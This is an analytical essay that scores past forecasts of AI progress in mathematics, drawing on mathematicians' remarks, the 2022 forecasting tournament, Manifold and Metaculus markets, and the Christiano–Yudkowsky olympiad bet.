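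The December score doesn't refute the remark. Glazer said that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, so at least a few Tier 3 problems were solved almost immediately, but a set of problems can "resist" even if some of them are solved. A few weeks later, OpenAI claimed that o3-mini had solved 28% of Tier 3. If that figure is right, it is harder to reconcile with "resist".

Scores on Tier 4, which is harder still, show that Tao was too pessimistic about AI. The record was 31% in January 2026. Yang-Hui He's *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 90% by that summer, roughly 20 months after Tao's remark. If "several years at least" means three or more, AI took a little over half the minimum time he predicted for the hardest problems. The usual version of the story gives the time as six weeks rather than 20 months.

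Gowers gave no date. He said that the problems he had looked at were mostly outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from olympiad problems. That ranking is fair for people, but AI systems made progress in the opposite order. OpenAI's in-house system solved a quarter of FrontierMath in December 2024, while the best public model in MathArena's test of the July 2025 olympiad still fell short of bronze. Even Glazer had assumed that problems harder for people would also be harder for AI.

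### Four interviews from before o3

Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Gowers, the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds and Evan Chen, mainly about when AI might automate most mathematical research. That is a far bigger goal than scoring well on a benchmark. The interviews are undated, but they discuss o1 and don't mention o3, so they are probably from late 2024.

All four thought it possible in principle. Borcherds gave the clearest date for AI overtaking humans at research. He expected it not in the next year but almost certainly in the next hundred, and settled on "about ten years or so". He put little weight on claims that machines would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had once told him the same about chess. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years, but that full automation might be possible within a decade with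 an investment like the Manhattan Project.

Neither forecast can be judged yet, because Tao's period runs until about 2028 and Borcherds's until about 2034, but Tao's forecast already looks doubtful. According to Yang-Hui He, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a counterexample in May 2026 to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports OpenAI's August announcement that an internal model had solved ten major open problems. Solving problems posed by others is only part of research, though it is the part most people would have named first.

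Tao explained his dates by saying that models were bad at learning from a failed attempt, and that in many research areas only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the failures, so models had little to learn from. The interviewees suggested recording people as they correct their own mistakes, or using proof checkers to generate artificial training data. Epoch AI adds that none of them mentioned using reinforcement learning to train a model to improve its own chains of reasoning. OpenAI had already done this with o1, and o3 came from the same approach.

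The mathematicians described the weaknesses of the 2024 models well, but apparently didn't consider the remedy that OpenAI was already using. Glazer later described progress on the weakness Tao had named, commenting that OpenAI's model often used longer reasoning to catch its own mistakes. Expert opinion here is often limited in this way, because mathematicians can see what a model gets wrong but can infer little from that about how long the fault will last.

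In the same interviews, Chen predicted that language models would be "really, really good" at producing new conjectures, since they can search the whole literature while people depend on chance meetings at conferences. So far, however, AI has made slower progress in conjecturing than in proving. As of September 2026, Yang-Hui He knew of no major conjecture that met the standard he and his colleagues had proposed, which requires that an AI produce the conjecture without human help, that people can state it clearly, and that it be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

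The interviewees were optimistic about formalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, but progress may still have been faster than they expected. Borcherds thought AI was "pretty close" to formalising a great deal of human mathematics. Tao expected that within around five years he could explain a proof to an assistant that would help formalise it. Yang-Hui He reports that in September 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a project expected to take a team of experts most of a decade.

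DeepMind's 2024 olympiad result had already surprised Gowers, who called AlphaProof's abilities "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". His remark implies that the result came earlier than he expected, but not how much earlier.

Three Fields medallists and an olympiad coach are not a representative sample of mathematicians, and reporters' summaries of wider opinion tend to be too vague to test. Picciano, a blogger, reprints the start of an article that the journal *Science* published shortly before o3. The article treated scores of under 2% on FrontierMath as a sign of how far AI was from disrupting mathematics, but added that experts expected models to catch up with the benchmark "sooner or later". Kevin Buzzard told the journal that AI had made only a small dent in mathematics, though people could see its potential. Later events could not have contradicted either statement. The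 August 2026 article by Understanding AI used a better method, because its reporter spoke to more than 20 people in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many of them were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future, although the most quoted remarks gave no sign of this.

### Besiroglu's interval

The best forecast from anyone involved in these benchmarks came from Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI. In the posts about o3 that thezvi reprints, he said his median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 had been 25%, with an 80% interval of 14% to 60%. o3 scored 25.2% about a year before that date.

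This forecast can be scored, unlike "several years". If he split the remaining 20% evenly, he gave a 10% chance to a score below 14% and another 10% to one above 60%. But the forecast seems to be known only from what he wrote after the result, so nobody can check it against an earlier record. People tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. If he did, his real median was lower or his interval narrower, and o3 surprised him more than the figures suggest. However, he was also admitting that he had been wrong about the timing, which someone trying to look good wouldn't invent.

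How unlikely would he have thought a score of 25% by 20 December 2024? He didn't say, and an interval for one date doesn't give the answer for another. But a rough estimate is possible. His median implies a 50% chance of reaching 25% by the end of 2025. Suppose he made the forecast at the launch, 418 days before that date, and thought the breakthrough equally likely to come at any time until it happened. The chance of its coming within the first 42 days is then

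1 − 0.5^(42/418) ≈ 0.067,

or about 7%, which is a surprise of 3.9 bits. The true figure was probably lower, since scores would normally need time to climb from 2%.

The forecast did much better on the question it was meant to answer, the score at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives that score as 40.7%, well inside his interval. A smooth curve through his three figures implies a roughly one in four chance of a score at least that high, or about 2 bits of surprise.

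Counting only models that Epoch AI could test itself makes the one-year gap smaller. The released version of o3 scored about 10% in April 2025. By 17 October, the best single run had reached 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). On that measure, models reached 25% between two and a half and eight and a half months before the date Besiroglu had forecast. That is a close forecast for a new benchmark on which every model had scored 2% or less.

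Others also found o3's result better or earlier than expected, though their statements are less exact than his. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, wrote that the result was "far better than our team expected so soon after release". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected this level of performance to take more than a year. A contributor to the benchmark, commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, was surprised both by the o3 models' scores and by how hard it was to explain in ordinary terms what they meant. The contributor added that the problems varied a great deal in how easily a solver could guess the answer. Some authors had treated resistance to guessing as a central requirement, whereas Daniel Litt, another mathematician, had written that he hadn't fully absorbed that requirement.

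The organisers were also wrong about their own test, which makes their expectations less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote in the launch announcement that a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. They had also rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of problems. Later additions and a stricter review may explain part of the eightfold difference, but its size suggests that the organisers had a poor idea of what they were measuring.

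### Memories of a 5% ceiling

Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who wrote problems for Tier 4, remembers much lower expectations than Besiroglu's. In his paper of November 2026, he writes that the feeling at FrontierMath's launch was that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not exceed 5%. He adds that they were at 10% to 25% within months.

If mathematicians did believe this, o3 scored five times their ceiling within six weeks, but the recollection is weak evidence that they did. Yang-Hui He joined the project in May 2025, half a year after the launch, so he is probably passing on what others told him about the mood. He dates the launch to December 2024 instead of November, and he doesn't say who held this view or how long they expected the machines to stay below 5%. He was also writing when models had nearly finished Tier 4, and a low number makes a story about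 reassured experts more striking.

It also conflicts with Besiroglu's account. Someone whose 80% interval begins at 14% thinks there is less than a 10% chance that scores will stay below 5% until the end of the following year. The two accounts could be true of different people, since the problem writers were mathematicians, many of whom had little reason to follow AI closely, whereas Besiroglu studied AI trends for a living. In that case, saying that the benchmark's authors were astonished would be accurate for some of them and an exaggeration for others.

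His description of the months after o3 fits other evidence better. According to Scientific American, Glazer had found by April 2025 that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions.

The same paper reports that in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy projected that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. He based this on computers having overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He says that he and others took the projection for a joke because it rested on two data points, but he now considers it conservative. It may turn out to be right, but two board games were not good evidence for it, and a correct date shouldn't make anyone more confident in the method's next prediction.

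Epoch AI made a better-founded optimistic forecast early in 2026, when it released a pilot set of problems that no human had solved. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* said AI systems seemed likely to solve such problems soon, and pointed to several of Erdős's questions that they had already settled. By that autumn, according to Yang-Hui He, AI alone had solved five of the 49 problems in the set, and people working with AI had solved another five. Most of these ten were in the lowest of four grades of importance, but one was in the highest.

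### Chollet and Knoop on the puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 organisers' reactions are easier to find than their forecasts. In a statement on 20 December 2024, reprinted in Willison (2024), François Chollet called o3's score "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT-family model had shown, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Mike Knoop said much the same that day.

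Chollet was revising his belief about what kind of system could solve the puzzles, more than about when they would be solved. He supported the claim of a break by noting that GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. At that rate, they wouldn't have reached o3's lower score of 75.7% until about 2081. That date shows how slowly GPT models had improved, but it doesn't indicate when Chollet expected the puzzles to be solved, since he knew how quickly the specialised entries to his own contest had been improving.

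*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market page, links to another market on a "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis bet" between Besiroglu and Knoop, which gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. Program synthesis means searching for a short program that turns each input into its output. The bet's title suggests that Knoop had earlier backed this approach against neural networks trained on large amounts of data. If so, o3 was evidence against a position Knoop had bet on, which makes his call for everyone to update their intuition more credible than ordinary praise for a new model.

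Besiroglu hasn't always been an optimist about AI progress either. The market on the page concerns a bet in which he and a partner took the side of slower progress, and a related market gave them a 2% chance of winning by 2030.

### Litt's warnings and what he later changed

After the olympiad results of July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that a gold-level score was "obviously immensely impressive" but obviously didn't mean that AI was about to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem (reprinted in Willison, 2025). Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that AI lacked much of what other long tasks require, such as planning, consistency and keeping track of a lot of material, but he wrote that some or all of these obstacles might be overcome soon, or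 might have been already.

That last sentence makes the warning almost impossible to refute. Not inferring too much from one result was good advice whatever happened next, for the reasons Burnham gave. But many readers would have come away thinking that research-level results were a long way off.

Litt said in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem, and that the ideas models gave him for his own research problems were almost always nonsense. He thought the gap between olympiad problems and good research was larger than some people believed. He also predicted that within ten years AI would not solve on its own any of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each.

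He had previously made a less cautious forecast, suggesting that AI might settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. He meant conjectures that somebody had stated in print and cared about, and he thought this had arguably happened by the time of the interview. The Erdős counterexample, a far more significant result than he had described, followed in May.

One of Litt's examples of a hard problem was solved sooner than he seems to have expected. It asks for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of an exceptional mathematical structure called M23. Litt said the US government could probably get it solved by spending a substantial part of its roughly $200 million annual mathematics budget on it. Yang-Hui He lists it among the open problems solved by the autumn of 2026. His list also includes, marked as unconfirmed, a September claim that Anthropic and OpenAI systems had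 settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. If the proof holds up and the systems found it without human help, Litt's ten-year forecast was wrong within eight months.

In a February 2026 statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt wrote that he now expected to lose a bet with Besiroglu, in which he had given AI about a 25% chance of producing papers as good as the year's best by 2030. In January he had called that estimate only "a little bit low". He also said he had misjudged existing models as well as future ones, which he thought had been "more apparent in the mood of my comments than their content".

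Litt's admission is useful because readers mostly take a general impression from remarks of this kind. A strict scorer would have to mark his sentences from July 2025 as correct or untestable, but he concluded that they gave the wrong impression. He could say so only because he knew what he had believed when he wrote them. Only Tao, Gowers and the *Science* experts can make the same correction to their own remarks.

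Litt maintains the distinction behind his warning. In *Daniel Litt*, a September interview, Li and Litt (2026) describe the Erdős result as autonomous and impressive, but treat solving problems as only one part of mathematics. Litt still finds the models weak at building theories and working out which questions to ask.

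## Forecasting tournaments, prediction platforms and surveys

Most of the mathematicians' remarks were too vague to score. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers collect numerical forecasts before the event and later compare them with what happened. The most informative one on AI and mathematics is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

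### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or catastrophic risk in general. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a later project by the same institute, people can qualify as superforecasters by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or by building up a very accurate record on the public site Good Judgment Open.

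XPT participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had seen neither ChatGPT nor a reasoning model when they made their forecasts.

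Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading questions on long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI systems later achieved. The table adds the surprise in bits.

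| Result | Superforecasters | Surprise | AI experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

Both groups found the olympiad result the most surprising of the four. Three contests took place between the end of the tournament and the gold-level scores, so the 2.3% forecast averages less than 1% per contest. AI nearly reached gold a year earlier, when Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short, although they took far longer than the students' time limit.

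Better language models could improve all four results at once, so the results are not four separate pieces of evidence. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four results happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the results were bound to happen together, those chances could be as high as 2.3% and 8.6%. The outcome favours the experts by a factor of about 65 on the first assumption, but only about 4 on the second.

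Hadshar counts only five AI experts on one of the tournament's two main questions about the arrival of very capable AI and nine on the other, compared with around 30 superforecasters. If the olympiad question attracted similar numbers, one or two optimists could account for much of the gap between the groups, even as measured by the smaller factor.

Small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least an even chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, but about 38% agreed that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Two extra years can hardly explain that difference. If the olympiad forecasts were as sensitive to wording, someone who wrote 2% might have written 5% in answer to a different phrasing, which would reduce the surprise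 from 5.6 bits to 4.3 but still leave a large miss.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over months of discussion, neither of the two groups materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share good arguments. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. The superforecasters' growing agreement could make their forecast look more certain than the evidence justified.

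The teams' written arguments about advanced AI help explain the low forecasts. Some participants pointed out that recent progress had been impressive and faster than predicted. Others replied that this put too much weight on the recent past. They argued that making models bigger might start to bring smaller gains, and that further progress would then need new breakthroughs. The skeptics were partly right, because the olympiad models relied on more than size. But OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, less than two years after the tournament closed.

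### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple extrapolation

The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected green technology to advance much faster than it did.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

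The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. If the participants had raised all their forecasts of technological progress, they would have been more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The results therefore support, at most, raising forecasts of AI progress, and the evidence for that comes from only a few related questions.

The AI experts' lead is harder to interpret because experts expected more progress than superforecasters did on both climate questions as well as all four AI questions. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known more, or they may have shared the optimism that experts often have about their own field, which happened to be right this time. Across the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally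 accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

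A simple forecast of "no change", however, would have ruled out olympiad gold, since no AI had come close by October 2022, and there was no series of olympiad scores to extrapolate from. Extrapolation suits a benchmark such as MATH better, because developers report a new score with nearly every model. Even then, the forecaster has to decide whether to extend the trend from the last year or the last five years.

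### Two rounds of forecasts on MATH

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark in an earlier contest, which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in mid-2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then scored 50.3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that results like this fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

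That miss became clear in the summer of 2022, while the larger tournament was under way. Its superforecasters still gave only a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that models later reached.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 turned out well. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. These results, one slightly below his median and one somewhat above it, are consistent with his having no strong bias, but two results are too few to establish that.

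It is less clear whether the experts generally did better than the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that by the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that experts had underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters had. The two accounts may refer to different rounds. If so, the researchers were further off at first but improved faster, which would also fit their smaller errors in the 2022 tournament.

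### Prices before the olympiad

Traders in a prediction market can keep buying and selling until the event, so its prices can show what people expected in 2025, unlike forecasts from a tournament that closed in 2022. On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, a price of 43% means that traders collectively put the chance of a "yes" at roughly 43%.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* covered only the 2025 contest. A system had to keep to the students' time limits and couldn't use the internet, but it could use any amount of computation and write either formal or prose proofs. A company had a month after the contest to report its result.

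Saved copies of the page show how the price changed. Their order is clear from the number of people who had traded in the market, which can only rise. Traders were discussing DeepMind's silver-level result of July 2024 as recent news in the earliest copy and citing a paper from June 2025 in the latest. The table compares these prices with the tournament's forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance of gold by July 2025 | Surprise in bits |
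|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| October 2022 | AI experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| After July 2024 | Manifold, 52 traders | 77% | 0.4 |
| Later | Manifold, 142 traders | 69% | 0.5 |
| Later still | Manifold, 216 traders | 52% | 0.9 |
| Mid-June 2025 or after | Manifold, 329 traders | 43% | 1.2 |

A second, much larger market supports the last figure. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* concerned a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It had about 2,900 traders and stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before the first exam.

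The gold-level score was therefore very surprising compared with the forecasts of October 2022, mildly surprising compared with those of July 2025, and hardly surprising compared with the traders' view soon after DeepMind's silver-level result. Much of the change in forecasts came in 2024, when the second market's page shows jumps of 20 and 30 points alongside news about DeepMind's result and OpenAI's first reasoning model.

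The table also shows that traders in this market became less confident shortly before the event happened, although forecasts usually improve as an event approaches. Their comments suggest why. One pointed out that public language models had done badly on the 2025 USAMO. Another posted a simple puzzle about circles that o3 got wrong on every try. A third thought Terence Tao had implied in a podcast interview that AI couldn't solve the problems in the time allowed, and suspected that Tao had inside information.

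Another trader guessed that people proposing olympiad problems would first test them on a language model and adjust them until it couldn't solve them. Others replied that the jury chose problems to test students and had no reason to think about AI. The exam was unusually easy apart from its last problem.

Traders were judging mainly from public models, which were bad at olympiad proofs, and they couldn't see the companies' experimental models. Lowering the price was reasonable given the information they had.

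Even a well-calibrated market sometimes moves the wrong way. If many such markets stand at 77%, at most about 40% of them can later fall to 43%, since 77% of the whole group must still end in "yes". Of those that fall, 43% will end in "yes", so at most about 17% of all the markets can fall from 77% to 43% and then end in "yes". That is unusual, but not enough to prove that the traders made a mistake.

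Besides mathematical ability, the price also reflected the chances that a company would enter, keep to the time limit and publish its result. Greg Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it. A price of 43% would have been consistent with his forecast if AlphaProof had been the only possible winner and there had been a 61% chance that Google released a qualifying result.

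Traders in the second market also had to guess how Christiano and Yudkowsky would judge the result. One trader on Manifold repeatedly decided not to bet because solutions appear online almost immediately after the contest, and new models would have been exposed to them by the market's deadline at the end of the year. The trader didn't think anyone could be more than 80% sure that the two men would accept a result from such a model as fair.

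The prices also did not distinguish between kinds of AI. One trader thought the most likely winner was "something like AlphaProof". If most traders agreed, they would have given a language model writing in prose much less than a 43% chance, and the method would have surprised them more than the score.

### Metaculus and the open-source condition

Around the time Manifold's price was near 70%, a trader complained that the price on real-money markets was only 30%. Another replied that those markets were probably about an open-source AI, one whose developers make it publicly available. The best-known olympiad question on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting, also requires the AI to be open-source.

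That question asks when an open-source AI will win gold, and it has been open since March 2021, on Metaculus. The community's median hardly moved around the time of the 2025 contest:

| Date of copy | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | July 2026 (Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*) |
| 4 July 2025 | 21 June 2026 (Metaculus) |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 (qumeric's question page) |

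The Metaculus question required an open model. OpenAI and DeepMind kept their olympiad models closed, so the July 2025 scores couldn't settle the question, and it was still unresolved that November. Those scores therefore don't show that AI beat the Metaculus forecast by a year, since someone could consistently expect a closed model to win in 2025 and an open one in 2026. The openness condition was well known; *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, for example, explicitly drops it from an otherwise similar bet.

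RedNote's perfect score in July 2026 came much closer to the forecast event, because the company planned to release its model openly. The forecast's exact terms determine whether a release after the contest counts. The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI olympiad prize, required developers to publish the system before the first day of the contest.

The November 2025 forecast was also partly out of date. Its range began on 15 July 2025, which had already passed without the question resolving, so some forecasters had probably not updated their answers. In total, 297 people had taken part, only 16 more than in October 2024.

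A separate question on Metaculus, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, did not require the model to be open-source. In December 2024, the median forecast was 21 November 2025. By 4 July 2025 it had moved later, to 10 January 2026, in line with the falling price on Manifold. The experimental models didn't meet this question's condition either. Huang and Yang's result with Gemini 2.5 Pro might have met it, depending on whether a public model still counts when third-party software guides it through many drafts.

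Only 15 people had answered the December 2024 version, and they put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025, although that year's olympiad wasn't until July. Either they thought success on an old paper would count, or they drew a smooth curve without considering when the olympiad takes place. Either way, a difference of a few months between two such medians means very little.

Another Metaculus question had stricter terms and lower odds. It asked when someone would win the main prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Eleven days before the 2025 exams, forecasters gave a 17% chance that this would happen in 2025, well under half the probability on Manifold that any AI system would win gold. The chances they gave to the different years added up to about 109%, so each is approximate.

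### Harder questions after July 2025

Forecasters have since had to consider harder targets than a gold-level score. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would be capable of a perfect score on the Putnam contest was 10 March 2028. The range was April 2026 to September 2034, and only 48 people had answered.

A forecast of more than two years seemed reasonable even so soon after two gold-level scores, because a perfect score requires a system to solve the hardest problem too, and both companies' models had scored zero on theirs. The forecast looked less reasonable by July 2026, when Huawei and RedNote reported perfect olympiad scores. Those reports don't resolve the Putnam question, but they weaken the argument that the hardest problem would delay AI for years.

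The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) then turned to research mathematics, surveying 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. For one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by various dates. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in Daniel Litt's forecast, which concerned AI solving such a problem on its own. If mathematicians used an AI's key idea to complete a proof, the survey's condition could be met while Litt's forecast remained correct.

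Survey questions can also cause confusion when they ask people to predict other people's judgments, because the answer is not the same as the respondent's own probability that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal and others criticised how the institute had presented the panel's answers to one such question.

The next large test of the 2022 participants' forecasts comes in 2030. They forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, a wider relative gap than on olympiad gold. Hadshar reports that the experts' figure comes from just five people.

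## Public bets on when AI would win olympiad gold

In November 2021, almost a year before the tournament's forecasts closed, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing online about how AI would progress. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, with large economic effects along the way. Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, thought sudden jumps were quite possible and very hard to foresee. They wanted to find an event in the next few years that they would give clearly different probabilities.

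Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky suggested several outcomes that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect those either. The only such disagreement they found was about when AI would win olympiad gold.

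### How they reached 8% and 16%

Christiano's first figures were much lower than the one he ended up with.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Gold in 2024, first reaction | about 1% |
| Gold within three years, after a little more thought | about 2% |
| Gold by the end of 2025 | under 4% |
| Gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, after reading old papers | 8% |

Christiano made the last change after going through the ten papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagining how a very good theorem-proving program would do on each. Gold looked possible in two of those years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He had been at the olympiad in 2008, and he later described his first figures as a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. He made the revision within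 a week, so AI progress did not cause it.

Yudkowsky reached his figure more simply. Someone in the discussion mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025, and he doubled it to "at least 16%". When he noticed the Challenge's publication requirement, he dropped it from his forecast. He was therefore forecasting an easier event than the one on Metaculus, and for the same event the two forecasts may have differed by less than a factor of two.

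His argument for going higher was that theorem proving had received little investment, the existing methods seemed odd to him, and one good idea might produce a jump. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of striking results in 2023 and then gold in 2024. He also doubted that anyone could reliably rule out a specific AI achievement more than about two years ahead. Christiano replied that this depended on how long and steady the trend was, and that there was almost no trend in this case. Gold came three years and eight months after the exchange.

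### The terms

Christiano set out the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved a few olympiad problems. Neither man staked money, but the winner would get what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning that observers should trust his judgment somewhat more. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the students' time limits, but its developer didn't have to release it. Yudkowsky never raised his estimate of "at least 16%", so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

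The terms of the bet stayed ambiguous for more than three years. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano was forecasting a system built before that July's olympiad. Traders on Manifold argued about whether a new OpenAI model could settle the bet by solving the 2024 olympiad problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He wrote that he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had until December to attempt the 2025 problems.

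Before the 2025 exams, he also posted on Manifold detailed conditions under which he would concede. The main conditions appear below, beside what the companies reported.

| Christiano's condition | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold, ignoring partial credit | Five solutions, exactly enough |
| One final proof per problem, which the system may choose from many drafts | Both companies submitted one |
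| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies said they kept to this |
| An attempt less than a week after the contest | OpenAI announced its score three days after the second exam, DeepMind five |
| System and settings chosen before the exam | Known only from the companies' accounts |
| Grading by the company allowed, if defensible | OpenAI hired its own graders; olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs |

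These conditions sensibly address several of the later complaints. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose between them, but it couldn't run a hundred full attempts and report the best. If a hundred companies each made one attempt, a single success would settle the bet, so the 8% had to cover the chance that any entrant would succeed, even by luck. Christiano also said he didn't want to quibble over 6 points versus 7, which later mattered because neither company scored more than the minimum for gold.

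According to a comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". This account is second-hand, but it fits the market's rules, which required one of the two men to acknowledge that an AI had succeeded.

### What the winner gained

The credit in such a bet is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities given to what happened.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Credit |
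|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Under this scheme, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Without a gold, they would have given Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. This is equivalent to each man starting with $1,000 and Christiano risking $333 to win $45.

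The terms were fair by both men's estimates, despite the unequal stakes. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits. By Christiano's estimate, Christiano would gain about 0.04 bits on average. At those rates, either man would have needed at least 20 such bets to expect a total gain of 1 bit. Christiano said in the post that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

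Yudkowsky won because he was less wrong, and he hadn't predicted the result in any ordinary sense. He had given an 84% chance to no gold. The result was a surprise of 2.6 bits for him and 3.6 for Christiano, whose forecast was close to the 8.6% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. A reader who commented on the post with a forecast of 30% did better than either, with a surprise of 1.7 bits, and when asked for reasons offered only an intuition that the problem would prove easier than most people thought. (With enough commenters, somebody's intuition will look good afterwards.)

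Another reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about weights into a footnote. He said the bet compared what each man had come up with after a few hours' thought, while the interesting question was whose overall picture of AI was right. He added that the result would provide little evidence about anyone's skill at extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment, since theorem proving hadn't been one.

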